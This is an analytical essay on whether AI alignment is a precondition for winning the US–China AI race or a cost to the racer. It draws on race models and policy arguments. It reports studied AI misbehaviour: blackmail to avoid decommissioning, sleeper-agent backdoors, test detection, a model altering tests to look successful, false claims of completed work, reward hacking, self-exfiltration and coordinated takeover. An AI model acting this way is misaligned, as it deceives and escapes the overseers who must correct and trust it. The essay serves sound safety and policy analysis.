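# Is alignment a precondition for winning an AI race, or a cost that slows the racer?

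## What winning, alignment and safety cost mean in this dispute

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians in Washington usually call the competition a race. The companies that build these systems devote staff, money and time to making them safe. People who want the United States to win disagree about whether this work helps the country or slows it down.

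One camp holds that safety is part of national power because a country cannot win with an AI system it cannot steer. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, states this view bluntly in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024). The group argues that powerful AI that ignores its builders' goals leaves them weaker, like a missile that explodes on the launch pad, so it would not matter if China got such a system first.

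The other camp argues that safety work takes time, that a rival who skips it saves that time, and that the most powerful technology in history could then belong to an authoritarian government. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* lays out this reasoning before arguing against it, and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that "every month counts." Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further when he ordered AI into a range of military systems, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*).

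These positions contradict each other less than their slogans suggest, because alignment can be necessary for winning and still slow the racer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they grant that it is quicker and easier to build very capable AI if one ignores safety. The camps disagree about how much a rival gains by skipping alignment.

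In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies in the race against a changing group of dozens in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, ranked first among public models on a widely used index that combines many tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model. Rendall and colleagues judge that systems of this generation already do a crucial share of the engineering of new AI.

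### Errors and wrong goals

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developer or operator intends, and misaligned if it does not. Training can produce misalignment unintentionally. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the system tries things and receives a reward when the result looks good, which strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. But the reward only approximates what people want, and a capable system often finds unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the reward shapes what the system does without determining why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training and lead to different behavior only when circumstances change. Testing provides limited reassurance because the newest systems can frequently tell a test from real use and sometimes change their behavior accordingly.

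Plenty of bad output is not caused by misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. An agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. A system is misaligned if it confidently gives an answer that it knows is wrong but that is good enough to survive human checking. The paper uses "know" loosely, to include an ingrained bias or a model whose training has convinced it that some harmful act is good. Misalignment in this sense requires neither malice nor consciousness.

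The distinction matters for the race because ordinary engineering can fix mistakes, and one of the remedies that Shah and colleagues list is to make the system more capable, which a developer in a hurry wants to do anyway. Misalignment probably gets worse as capability grows, because the further a system's abilities exceed those of its overseers, the harder they find it to judge its work. The Center for AI Policy conflates the two problems. Its examples of chatbots that invent peace treaties and a military system that confuses North Korea with Italy are mistakes. It also worries about a system that pretends to accept its trainers' guidance and then follows its own goals once in use. Only this second worry supports the claim that greater capability makes the trouble worse.

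Both camps are concerned with AI well beyond today's systems. Transformative AI means AI able to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Much of the literature discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people and could well be transformative. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work; Rendall and colleagues compare the gap to that between people and fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that does AI research might build better AI researchers, which might in turn build better ones. It is unclear how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect it sooner. Sceptics reply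 that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible," and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) also counts temporary losses. If an agent escapes its test environment and engineers shut it down two days later, that is a loss of control under the wider definition, but probably not under the narrower one. Misalignment is the most commonly suspected cause, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control in other ways too.

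### Four meanings of winning

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, which ended with a Moon landing. Winning in this sense means to **build first**, that is, to have the most capable system, or one past some threshold such as AGI, before anybody else. A race needs a goal of this kind, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI*; there is no GDP race, for example. The goal they propose is any AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every rival. Whether such a point exists is disputed. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), sees no finish line.

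A country can also win by being the **first to deploy AI widely**. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticizes security officials for preparing for a short race to AGI when, it argues, the contest will be a long one over adoption. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides AI into chips, the models trained on them, and the applications built from the models. In its account, China accepts somewhat weaker models for now and bets on applications. A better American model might be answering questions in a data center while its Chinese counterpart already steers robots, drones and missiles. In GZERO Media's *What is the "AI race" anyway?*, the analyst Heather West likewise says the United States is racing to build the most capable model and China to get the most users.

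Neither kind of success automatically brings **lasting advantage**, the sense of winning in which a country turns AI into economic or military strength that rivals cannot quickly match. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, which Andrew Lohn wrote for a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes how development must lead to deployment, then to competitive advantage, then to victory, and any of these steps can fail. Better AI may be decisive in one use and negligible or even counterproductive in another, depending on other bottlenecks and how the adversary responds. Furman expects the very best model to matter for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may not work, but much less for the rest of the economy. Arbel and Tokson are more sceptical, arguing that AI knowledge leaks so fast that a military win would last only if the winner permanently disabled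 the loser. The main reason to doubt them is that if AI improves AI, a small head start could compound. They answer that diminishing returns are the norm in technology and that power and hardware will limit this compounding.

In the last sense, winning means **coming through with one's own society intact**, judged by the country's own condition, whatever happens to its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this formally by separating a safe win from a risky one. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from an uncontrolled system to exceed 1, so the damage can outweigh everything the winner hoped to gain.

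Suppose that country A finishes a transformative system while country B has nothing comparable. Country A asks the system to design and run new power stations, which are built in record time. But during training the system acquired the goal of securing resources for its own computing, so it sends most of the electricity to its own data centers, locks the engineers out of the controls and leaves hospitals and factories without power. Center for AI Policy sketches a case like this. Country A has built first by any test and arguably deployed first too, but it has not come through intact, while country B still has electricity. B could be harmed as well if the system were instead designing biological weapons and released one, because the disease could cross the border.

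### Research, law and slowing down

Safety cost is the time, money, computing power or model ability that someone gives up to make a system safer. Estimating it requires specifying the kind of safety, and American politicians have objected to quite different things. Hegseth was willing to accept imperfect alignment, Senator Ted Cruz warned against "European style regulations," and Vice President JD Vance feared what would follow if the country paused development to work on safety. Arbel and Tokson quote all three as making the same race argument, but an estimate of the cost of better alignment, regulation or a pause is of little use in estimating the other two.

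*Alignment research and training* is work developers do on the system itself. In the plan of Shah and colleagues, AI helps people judge the output of other AI, developers train the model on those judgments, and they look for situations where it needs more oversight in order to behave well everywhere. In case this fails, they also monitor the system and restrict its access, as a company would with an employee it does not trust. All this takes researchers and computing power. It may also make the model less capable or more expensive to run than the same model unaligned, and that part of the safety cost is called the alignment tax. The tax can be zero or negative, because some alignment training also gives customers what they want, as when companies use reinforcement learning to remove invented facts and rude or unhelpful answers.

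*Legal duties* come from outside the company. The main American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Astral Codex Ten, such laws require the largest developers to publish the rules their models must follow, write and disclose a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether a model could help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could. Complying takes staff, adds complexity and causes some delay. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. That burden falls on applications, so it affects who deploys widely first far more than who builds first.

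*Deliberate slowing* is the only kind of safety measure meant to cause delay. Pacing means slowing the development of the most advanced AI without stopping it, for instance by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes pacing from holding back finished models for safety tests, because AI capabilities inside the company keep growing during the tests. A full pause goes further than either, and most of its advocates want it only if China also agrees.

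How much a racer loses by slowing alone depends on its lead, which is how far one country's or company's best AI is ahead of a rival's, in months or in computing power. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The loss also depends on drafting, the progress a follower gains by copying a leader's outputs, methods or data at lower cost. The word comes from cycling, where the rider behind meets less wind. If the leader slows, the follower has less to copy.

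### Useless, harmful or undeployable

The claim that alignment is a precondition for winning has several versions, some stronger than others, and the Center for AI Policy moves between them within a few sentences. All of them are consistent with a country *building* a misaligned system first.

The most sweeping version of the claim is that a misaligned system is useless to its owner and so can't bring a lasting advantage. This fits a system that fails at its tasks, but it fits poorly with the power station example, where the system was dangerous because it was so competent. Developers also evidently get a good deal of work out of systems they cannot fully trust, at least at today's level of ability. Rendall and colleagues cite agents that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, in the same years in which coding agents became central to AI engineering.

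According to the launch-pad argument, a misaligned transformative AI hurts the people who build it, so building one first is not a win. This could be true even if the system does valuable work for a while. The builder is the obvious first victim because the system runs on the builder's computers before it runs anywhere else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how the danger might grow there as a company hands its AI research to misaligned agents and each misaligned successor is more capable than the last. Anyone making this argument still has to show that the harm would be large enough to cancel the gains from being first.

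According to the deployment argument, a developer who cannot show that its system is aligned will not be allowed, or will not dare, to use it. This is true only if someone, whether a regulator, a customer or a general, refuses to accept such a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one tool for making that decision, the safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. As of February 2026, the report found no established mechanism for checking a developer's own decision to accept a risk before release. Competition may make refusal even less likely. Arbel and Tokson expect a military race to push commanders into delegating more to AI than they can supervise, and they point to the war in Ukraine, where both armies use drones that can select and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

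The deployment argument has another gap, which more caution alone would not close. If a system recognizes its tests and behaves well in them, or if the agents that run the tests sabotage them, the developer sees good results and deploys the system in good faith. Nobody has a reason to refuse, so any remaining protection must come from the safeguards around the system.

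## Two arguments that an unaligned system cannot win a race

The launch-pad argument takes its name from a short post that the Center for AI Policy published on 19 August 2024. Six days earlier, in *You Can’t Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Cybersecurity* (2024), the group had warned that foreign hackers could take away any lead American companies built up. In the new post, it argues that even if the companies kept the hackers out, their lead would be worthless without alignment. The group is arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. He expects billions of automated scientists to invent new weapons day and night, which would give whoever leads in superintelligence a decisive military advantage.

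The group's answer comes down to five steps:

1. A trained AI system does not share its developer's goals by default.
2. Human reviewers can correct this by rewarding better responses, and the method works tolerably well while the reviewers are more capable than the system.
3. Transformative AI reverses that relation, because a system that does a decade of military research in a few months is smarter than its trainers.
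4. Such a system may only pretend to accept their guidance. Once in use it follows its own goals, at the expense of its owner's servers, power supply or population.
5. A country therefore gains nothing by building it first, and loses nothing if a rival does.

The group compares the reversal in step 3 to bringing up a child who disagrees with its parents. A small child lies clumsily and can do little damage, so taking away its toys works fairly well. A teenager who still disagrees tells the parents what they want to hear and then sneaks out of the house. The group illustrates step 4 with an owner who asks a misaligned system to hack into an enemy's servers. The system may instead hack its owner's servers, which hold its reward function (the rule that scores its behavior), because controlling that rule is the most convenient way to get a high score. The group ends the post by recommending its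 own model legislation, with strong safety precautions and mandatory third-party evaluations for the most advanced systems.

### How well the steps hold up

The first step has good experimental support, though the group explains it in two incompatible ways. The post first describes an unaligned AI as mindlessly following a simple instruction, such as predicting the next word, and later as having goals of its own and hiding them. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute in Washington, describes two experiments that show how a system can move from the first condition towards the second. In one, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, an agent learned to run obstacle courses on which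 a coin always lay at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. Neither system was deceiving anyone, but each had learned something other than what its trainers wanted, and the second had done so even though its reward was correct.

Step 2 is too optimistic about the present. CNAS also describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, then do harm. These "sleeper agents" passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. The models were much less capable than their trainers overall, so hidden misbehavior can be hard to remove even well before the reversal. But the researchers planted the behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

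The inference in step 3 is weaker than it looks. A system could do ten years of research in a few months because its reasoning is too hard for any human to follow, or because it runs a million copies of a merely competent engineer without rest. In the second case, no staff could read all the work, but a human expert could understand any single piece of it, so people could check samples and have other AI systems check the rest. Sampling doesn't help if nobody can follow the work, and the group simply assumes that transformative AI will be of this kind.

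Even then, developers who can no longer judge a system's work may still be able to stop it. Holden Karnofsky takes the risk from misalignment seriously, but in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* he rejects the view that people are doomed if transformative AI arrives before anyone has worked out how to align it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy for this situation. Developers assume that they may end up building a misaligned model, and make it a top priority to test safeguards that would let them notice and correct the misalignment. Whether such safeguards would work against a system that understands them is an open question, and it is crucial for step 4.

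Step 4 needs a motive and an opportunity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual account of the motive. Power is useful for many purposes, so an intelligent agent with problematic objectives would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans even if it had no wish to harm them. There is some experimental evidence of models acting against their owners. In June 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave leading models access to email in a simulated company, where a model could discover that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to decommission the model. The models regularly resorted to blackmail. CNAS adds the fair caveats that critics called the scenarios unrealistic and that misbehavior in actual use had so far been milder than in experiments.

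The opportunity is more doubtful. A Lawfare review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would kill everyone, lists three questions they leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The launch-pad argument doesn't require an overthrow of humanity, but it does require a system that can beat its owner's defenses, and the post doesn't address how capable that system would have to be.

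### Useless and harmful are different claims

The group calls a misaligned AI "just as useless as a misaligned nuclear missile," but this overlooks how competent the system in its power station example would have to be. The difference matters because useless systems and competent but dangerous ones call for different policies. If misaligned systems were useless, buyers would soon find out and stop paying for them, so there would be little need for a law. Mandatory outside evaluations make sense if the system works well, its owner is pleased with it, and the danger is hidden.

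Factual errors also do little to show that an unaligned system can't win a race. Nobody should let a system that confuses North Korea with Italy control nuclear weapons, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch them, now or later. Armed forces do tolerate serious errors in other weapons. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft. According to CNAS, incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, and the United States kept using the system. Errors would hurt Aschenbrenner's automated scientists even less, since engineers can test a new engine design before they build a thousand engines.

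A misaligned model can also succeed commercially at today's level of ability. OpenAI tested GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, on conversations that resembled real use and found that the model sometimes invented citations or claimed to have done things it had not, even though its written reasoning showed otherwise. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a programming task so that it appeared to have succeeded. Customers bought both in large numbers. This was safe enough because a programmer who finds an altered test can restore it, and neither model could do much to stop its developer from changing it or switching it off.

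The launch-pad argument begins to apply when a system can defeat its own operator's safeguards and do more damage than its work is worth. CNAS identifies two abilities that would bring a system to this point. One is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there, where its operator cannot modify it or shut it down. As recently as 2025 this was not a pressing concern, because models lacked the hacking skill to get out of a reasonably secure environment. The other is the ability to do AI research. A misaligned model that writes training data for its successors and helps evaluate them could pass its goals on to them. Below this level, misalignment causes losses, as fraud does at a bank, but a country could well win a race despite them.

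In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith considers a higher threshold, the point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, human survival depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes several ways of reaching this point. A single system might be powerful enough by itself, which he thinks people can and should prevent. Several systems might succeed by coordinating. Or many might try to seize power without any agreement, for instance because a war has suddenly improved all their chances.

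The case most relevant to a race between countries is one in which AI systems coordinate to take over. An army that faces AI-run forces may need AI-run forces of its own, and the best defense against a superhuman hacker may be a superhuman AI that guards the network. Even if no single system dominates, more and more power then passes through AI systems as a group. Carlsmith thinks that if development continues unabated, some set of these systems will probably become able to take over unless people can keep them from coordinating. A country could cross this threshold without building anything that looks like a runaway machine, and he notes that it might happen without anyone knowing.

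### The missile comparison

On 24 October 1960, during the Soviet Union's missile race with the United States, the second stage of a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-16, ignited while the missile stood fuelled on its pad at Baikonur. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who led the program, had pressed for a launch before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November, and crews were making repairs and launch preparations at the same time. The fire killed Nedelin and dozens of others; a state commission later counted 78 dead.

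The R-16 flew successfully a little over three months later and entered service in November 1961. By 1965 the Soviet Union had deployed about two hundred. The older R-7 failed on its first two flights, in May and July 1957, but that October a version of it put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit. The Soviet Union lost lives and some months to haste but stayed in the race, so the accident that the Center for AI Policy chose as its image of certain defeat is one that a racer has survived and many racers have learned from.

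The engineers could recover because the failure was obvious to them, stayed near the pad, and left them free to try again. A failure involving a misaligned transformative AI might have none of these features.

A developer might well miss the failure. The robot arm looked successful to everyone watching it, and a language model can also adjust its behavior to its situation. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the internal features connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. CNAS also points out that a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound. A merely unreliable program for military supplies wastes some fuel here and there, while a misaligned one errs consistently in the same direction and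 may resist correction.

The damage could also spread beyond the builder. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths (the number is disputed) and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an AI system that had copied itself abroad could keep acting.

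The sharpest dispute is over whether there would be a second attempt. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that people get only one try at superintelligence. He gives the example of space probes, which nobody can reach and repair after launch. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander so that they could repair its software by radio from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive anything, including a correction. If an AI resisted correction, its developers would likewise be unable to fix their mistakes.

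Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built to stop a German invasion. The French command estimated that an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. The Germans got through quickly, and France fell in 1940. The French had learned a great deal from the First World War, but not enough, and they learned the lesson of the Ardennes too late to use it.

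Several researchers think that this understates what people can learn in advance. Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* quote Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to teach a lot about alignment, and Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may start to deceive before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working on similar problems with lower stakes. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker systems, as he had already said in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism.

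They disagree about how much of the learning carries over to a system that could win. Historical analogies can't settle that, and Yudkowsky's examples show only that careful people sometimes learn too little. The missile comparison therefore makes misalignment look fatal even at levels of ability where developers can fail, learn and try again, as they do now. It also understates the danger if a system ever passes the point where its operators can correct it.

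### If China gets there first

The group adds that it "won't matter" if China is first to a misaligned transformative AI. That is true if such a system is useless, or if it harms only the country that built it. An American strategist might even welcome the second outcome. But if the system, or a disease it releases, can spread across borders, it may harm Americans too, so it matters very much that China does not build one.

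The people most convinced of the danger draw this conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances until AI can proceed without the risk of human extinction. Such a treaty makes sense only if a reckless country endangers others as well as itself. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a forum post from 2024, likewise urges the American government to stop private companies from taking the risk and other powers from imposing it on everyone.

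So if the harm is global, the group's reassurance about China fails, but its main conclusion, that America gains nothing by building a misaligned system itself, still holds. America then has a reason to hold back a rival or help it with alignment, and can no longer look after only its own safety and ignore what happens in China. The group's argument doesn't cover the case where China builds an *aligned* system first, so it gives no reason to think that such a victory would be harmless to the United States. The formal race models address how a government should weigh these outcomes when it is unsure which kind of system it is building.

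### Aschenbrenner's deployment argument

Aschenbrenner, whom the Center for AI Policy criticized for overlooking alignment, had made a case for it more than a year earlier. In *Want to win the AGI race?* (March 2023), he told readers who wanted to beat China or simply build impressive products that alignment could turn out to be the "binding constraint" on using AGI. A binding constraint is the one that limits what someone can do. A factory with plenty of steel but no electricity can't make more cars by buying more steel. Similarly, in Aschenbrenner's view, a company with a very capable model but no convincing evidence of its safety makes no further progress by making the model more capable.

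His reason was that people would react. He thought forecasters went wrong by imagining today's world with one very powerful model added, and he admitted he had made the same mistake about Covid. In February 2020 he and others despaired because society seemed to ignore the virus, but a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expected public attention to AI to rise likewise, and saw early signs in the alarm over Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had made the front page of the *New York Times*. He also cited polls in which a majority wanted regulation like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies may sell them. He expected worse frights to follow, such as a demonstration of an AI that designs a bioweapon or copies itself across the internet. After that, he argued, a company's board, its employees and the national security establishment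 would not let the company use a model that many experts thought might go badly wrong. He asked readers to imagine submitting a drug with a similar risk to the FDA.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect this reaction to be wise. He agrees that the response to Covid was incompetent and that the lockdowns may have done more harm than good. But his argument works even if the reaction is clumsy, and an excessively cautious reaction strengthens it by raising the value of whatever would satisfy the public. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone fearing extinction, because a business would hesitate to use a future model throughout its operations if nobody could ensure that the model would obey the law.

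In his view, a developer needs an alignment solution clear enough to produce broad agreement that it works. He described the leading companies' plans at the time as a bet on improvising when the moment came. Even if improvising worked, he thought, the system's safety might remain so unclear until late in the process that nobody would permit its use. People who ask whether a superhuman AI will run amok will not accept "probably not" as an answer.

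In a footnote, he responds to the objection that the public may not react so strongly by arguing that a barrier in half of the possible futures would still make alignment extremely valuable. Suppose that using a system is worth 100 to its developer, and that there is an even chance that people will insist on convincing evidence of safety. Without the evidence, the developer can expect 50. Evidence that is certain to satisfy everyone is worth up to another 50. If the research has only a one-in-five chance of producing such evidence in time, its value drops to 10, which is still worth having if the research is cheap. But this calculation leaves out the rival. If nobody insists on evidence, a developer who spent a year producing it may have lost a year to the rival.

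The chance of success is hard to judge. CNAS (July 2026) called the science of alignment immature and likened it to a field that still needs discoveries, not an engineering problem that more money can quickly solve. Competition may also discourage companies from work that takes so long. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has instead given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Both can be true. A company will pay for the alignment that its current customers notice, but it may neglect the kind that only a much more capable system would need, which is the kind Aschenbrenner's argument is about.

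### Secrecy, rivals and a tolerant public

The public can only refuse a system it knows about. Aschenbrenner fears that rapid scientific progress driven by AGI could give China a decisive advantage, but nobody has to release a model to the public to get that progress. A company can use the model for its own research, and a government can use it to design weapons in a closed laboratory. Aschenbrenner counts on the security establishment to step in once it grasps that the technology is more powerful than nuclear weapons, but it might well do so and then classify everything. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not admit to the explosion until 1989, so the public could not respond to the accident by demanding safer missiles.

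Even in a secret program, where the public has no veto, officials have their own reasons to want a system that does what they tell it. CNAS makes a version of the deployment argument for these users. It argues that as AI becomes able to run long operations and write plans, the limit on its military use will be trust, and the advantage will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. Governments also have rules to build on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) holds that AI models must meet the same established risk thresholds as other defense systems, and traces the methods of risk analysis to American nuclear researchers who were themselves in an arms race with the Soviet Union.

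But CNAS also describe a pressure to relax the limits that organizations now place on what an AI system can see and do. The better the system gets, the more organizations lose by limiting it, because an excellent analyst is more useful with access to all the data, and an excellent hacker with an open internet connection. So the pressure rises with the system's ability, whether or not confidence in its alignment has risen too.

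A rival that faces no such demand is a more awkward problem for Aschenbrenner, because he offers the argument as a way to beat China. If the American public insists on proof and the Chinese leadership does not, alignment constrains only the United States. Investing in it may still be the best response available to an American company, which has to satisfy the American public. But the argument then becomes an explanation of why the United States is slower. In 2023 Aschenbrenner could worry less about this because he thought China was a few years behind. His later idea of using a lead to work on safety also depends on the United States having a lead.

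China's leaders may make demands of their own. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* suggests that they would be more worried about an AGI race endangering their regime than eager for its rewards. A party that intends to stay in power has an obvious interest in machines that obey it. But the resulting demand would be for control by the party, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials would require evidence as strong as Aschenbrenner expects Americans to require. CNAS reports that the Chinese military has been looking to bring language models into its command and intelligence systems.

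The public may also tolerate far more doubt than Aschenbrenner expected. Covid filled hospitals within weeks, and lockdowns were a response to deaths people could count. Experts may still disagree about the danger from a misaligned AI right up until the harm happens, while millions of people come to depend on the product. Alarm doesn't always lead to caution, either. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recalls how Sputnik frightened Americans who had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances. An admiral dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch," but the public wanted action, and the government spent heavily to catch up. All of Aschenbrenner's examples of future frights involve an AI that does something terrible, but if a Chinese breakthrough causes the fright, the public could demand more speed.

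Aschenbrenner's record as a forecaster gives some reason for doubt on this point in particular. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the predictions in his longer 2024 essay with events up to May 2026. The predictions about computing and infrastructure had substantial support, but the political changes he had proposed were mostly unfulfilled or had gone into reverse. This evidence is only indirect, because the 2024 essay made different claims from the 2023 one. The incidents of 2026 provided a more direct test, which was whether developers held back models they could not vouch for.

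### Real safety and believed safety

Aschenbrenner asks whether anyone would let a company deploy a system with a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and then notes that it is enough if people widely *believe* there is such a chance. This is what separates his argument from the launch-pad argument. A perfectly aligned system can sit unused because nobody can prove that it is aligned, and then the developer loses the race with a safe machine in the basement. The launch-pad argument has nothing to say about that case, because it needs a system that is really dangerous. The two together cover most of the possibilities:

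| | The people who decide are convinced that it is safe | They are not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is aligned** | They use it, and neither argument applies. | They hold it back. Only the deployment argument applies. |
| **The system is misaligned** | They use it in good faith. Only the launch-pad argument applies. | If they hold it back, the deployment argument applies. If they use it anyway, the launch-pad argument does. |

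Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can therefore dismiss the Center for AI Policy's argument but still has to answer Aschenbrenner's. Someone who expects governments to use whatever AI systems they have can dismiss Aschenbrenner's argument but not the Center's.

The two arguments also imply different actions for a developer. If the danger is real, only an aligned system will help, and a false proof of safety is worse than none. If the obstacle is other people's doubt, a persuasive demonstration removes it whether or not the system is aligned, and a company under pressure may find persuasion cheaper than alignment. CNAS warns government buyers of a closely related risk. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If buyers reject models for this, developers may train them to stop writing such things down, which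 can hide the problem without fixing it.

The two arguments also differ on whether to share alignment methods. Aschenbrenner wonders whether companies would keep alignment techniques secret from the public and other laboratories if those techniques determined who may sell AI. Under his argument, such secrecy would be sensible competition. But if a misaligned system anywhere can harm people everywhere, an American company with a working method should want its Chinese rivals to use it too.

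## Race models in which disaster also strikes the winner

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, racers may cut safety even when they fully understand that a misaligned system would ruin the country that builds it. That danger seems to give each government a strong reason to be careful, whatever its rivals do, but each also weighs a little extra risk against a better chance of being first.

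### Trading safety for the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Many later researchers have built on this model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

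A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

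Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. One team considers lowering its level by a small amount ε. The extra risk only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the highest capability a team can have. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e, because the rival's system would have worked with probability s. All the teams keep lowering their levels as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so they stop at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

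With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, both settle at a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen full safety. Each team takes into account that a disaster would destroy its own prize, but it counts that loss only for the races it wins, and a rival's careless win would hurt it just as much.

Three things make the race more or less dangerous. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for µ = 2, where differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as the whole range of precautions:

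| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity helps in every row. More teams usually make things worse, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own risks. (There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely comes first in a large field.)

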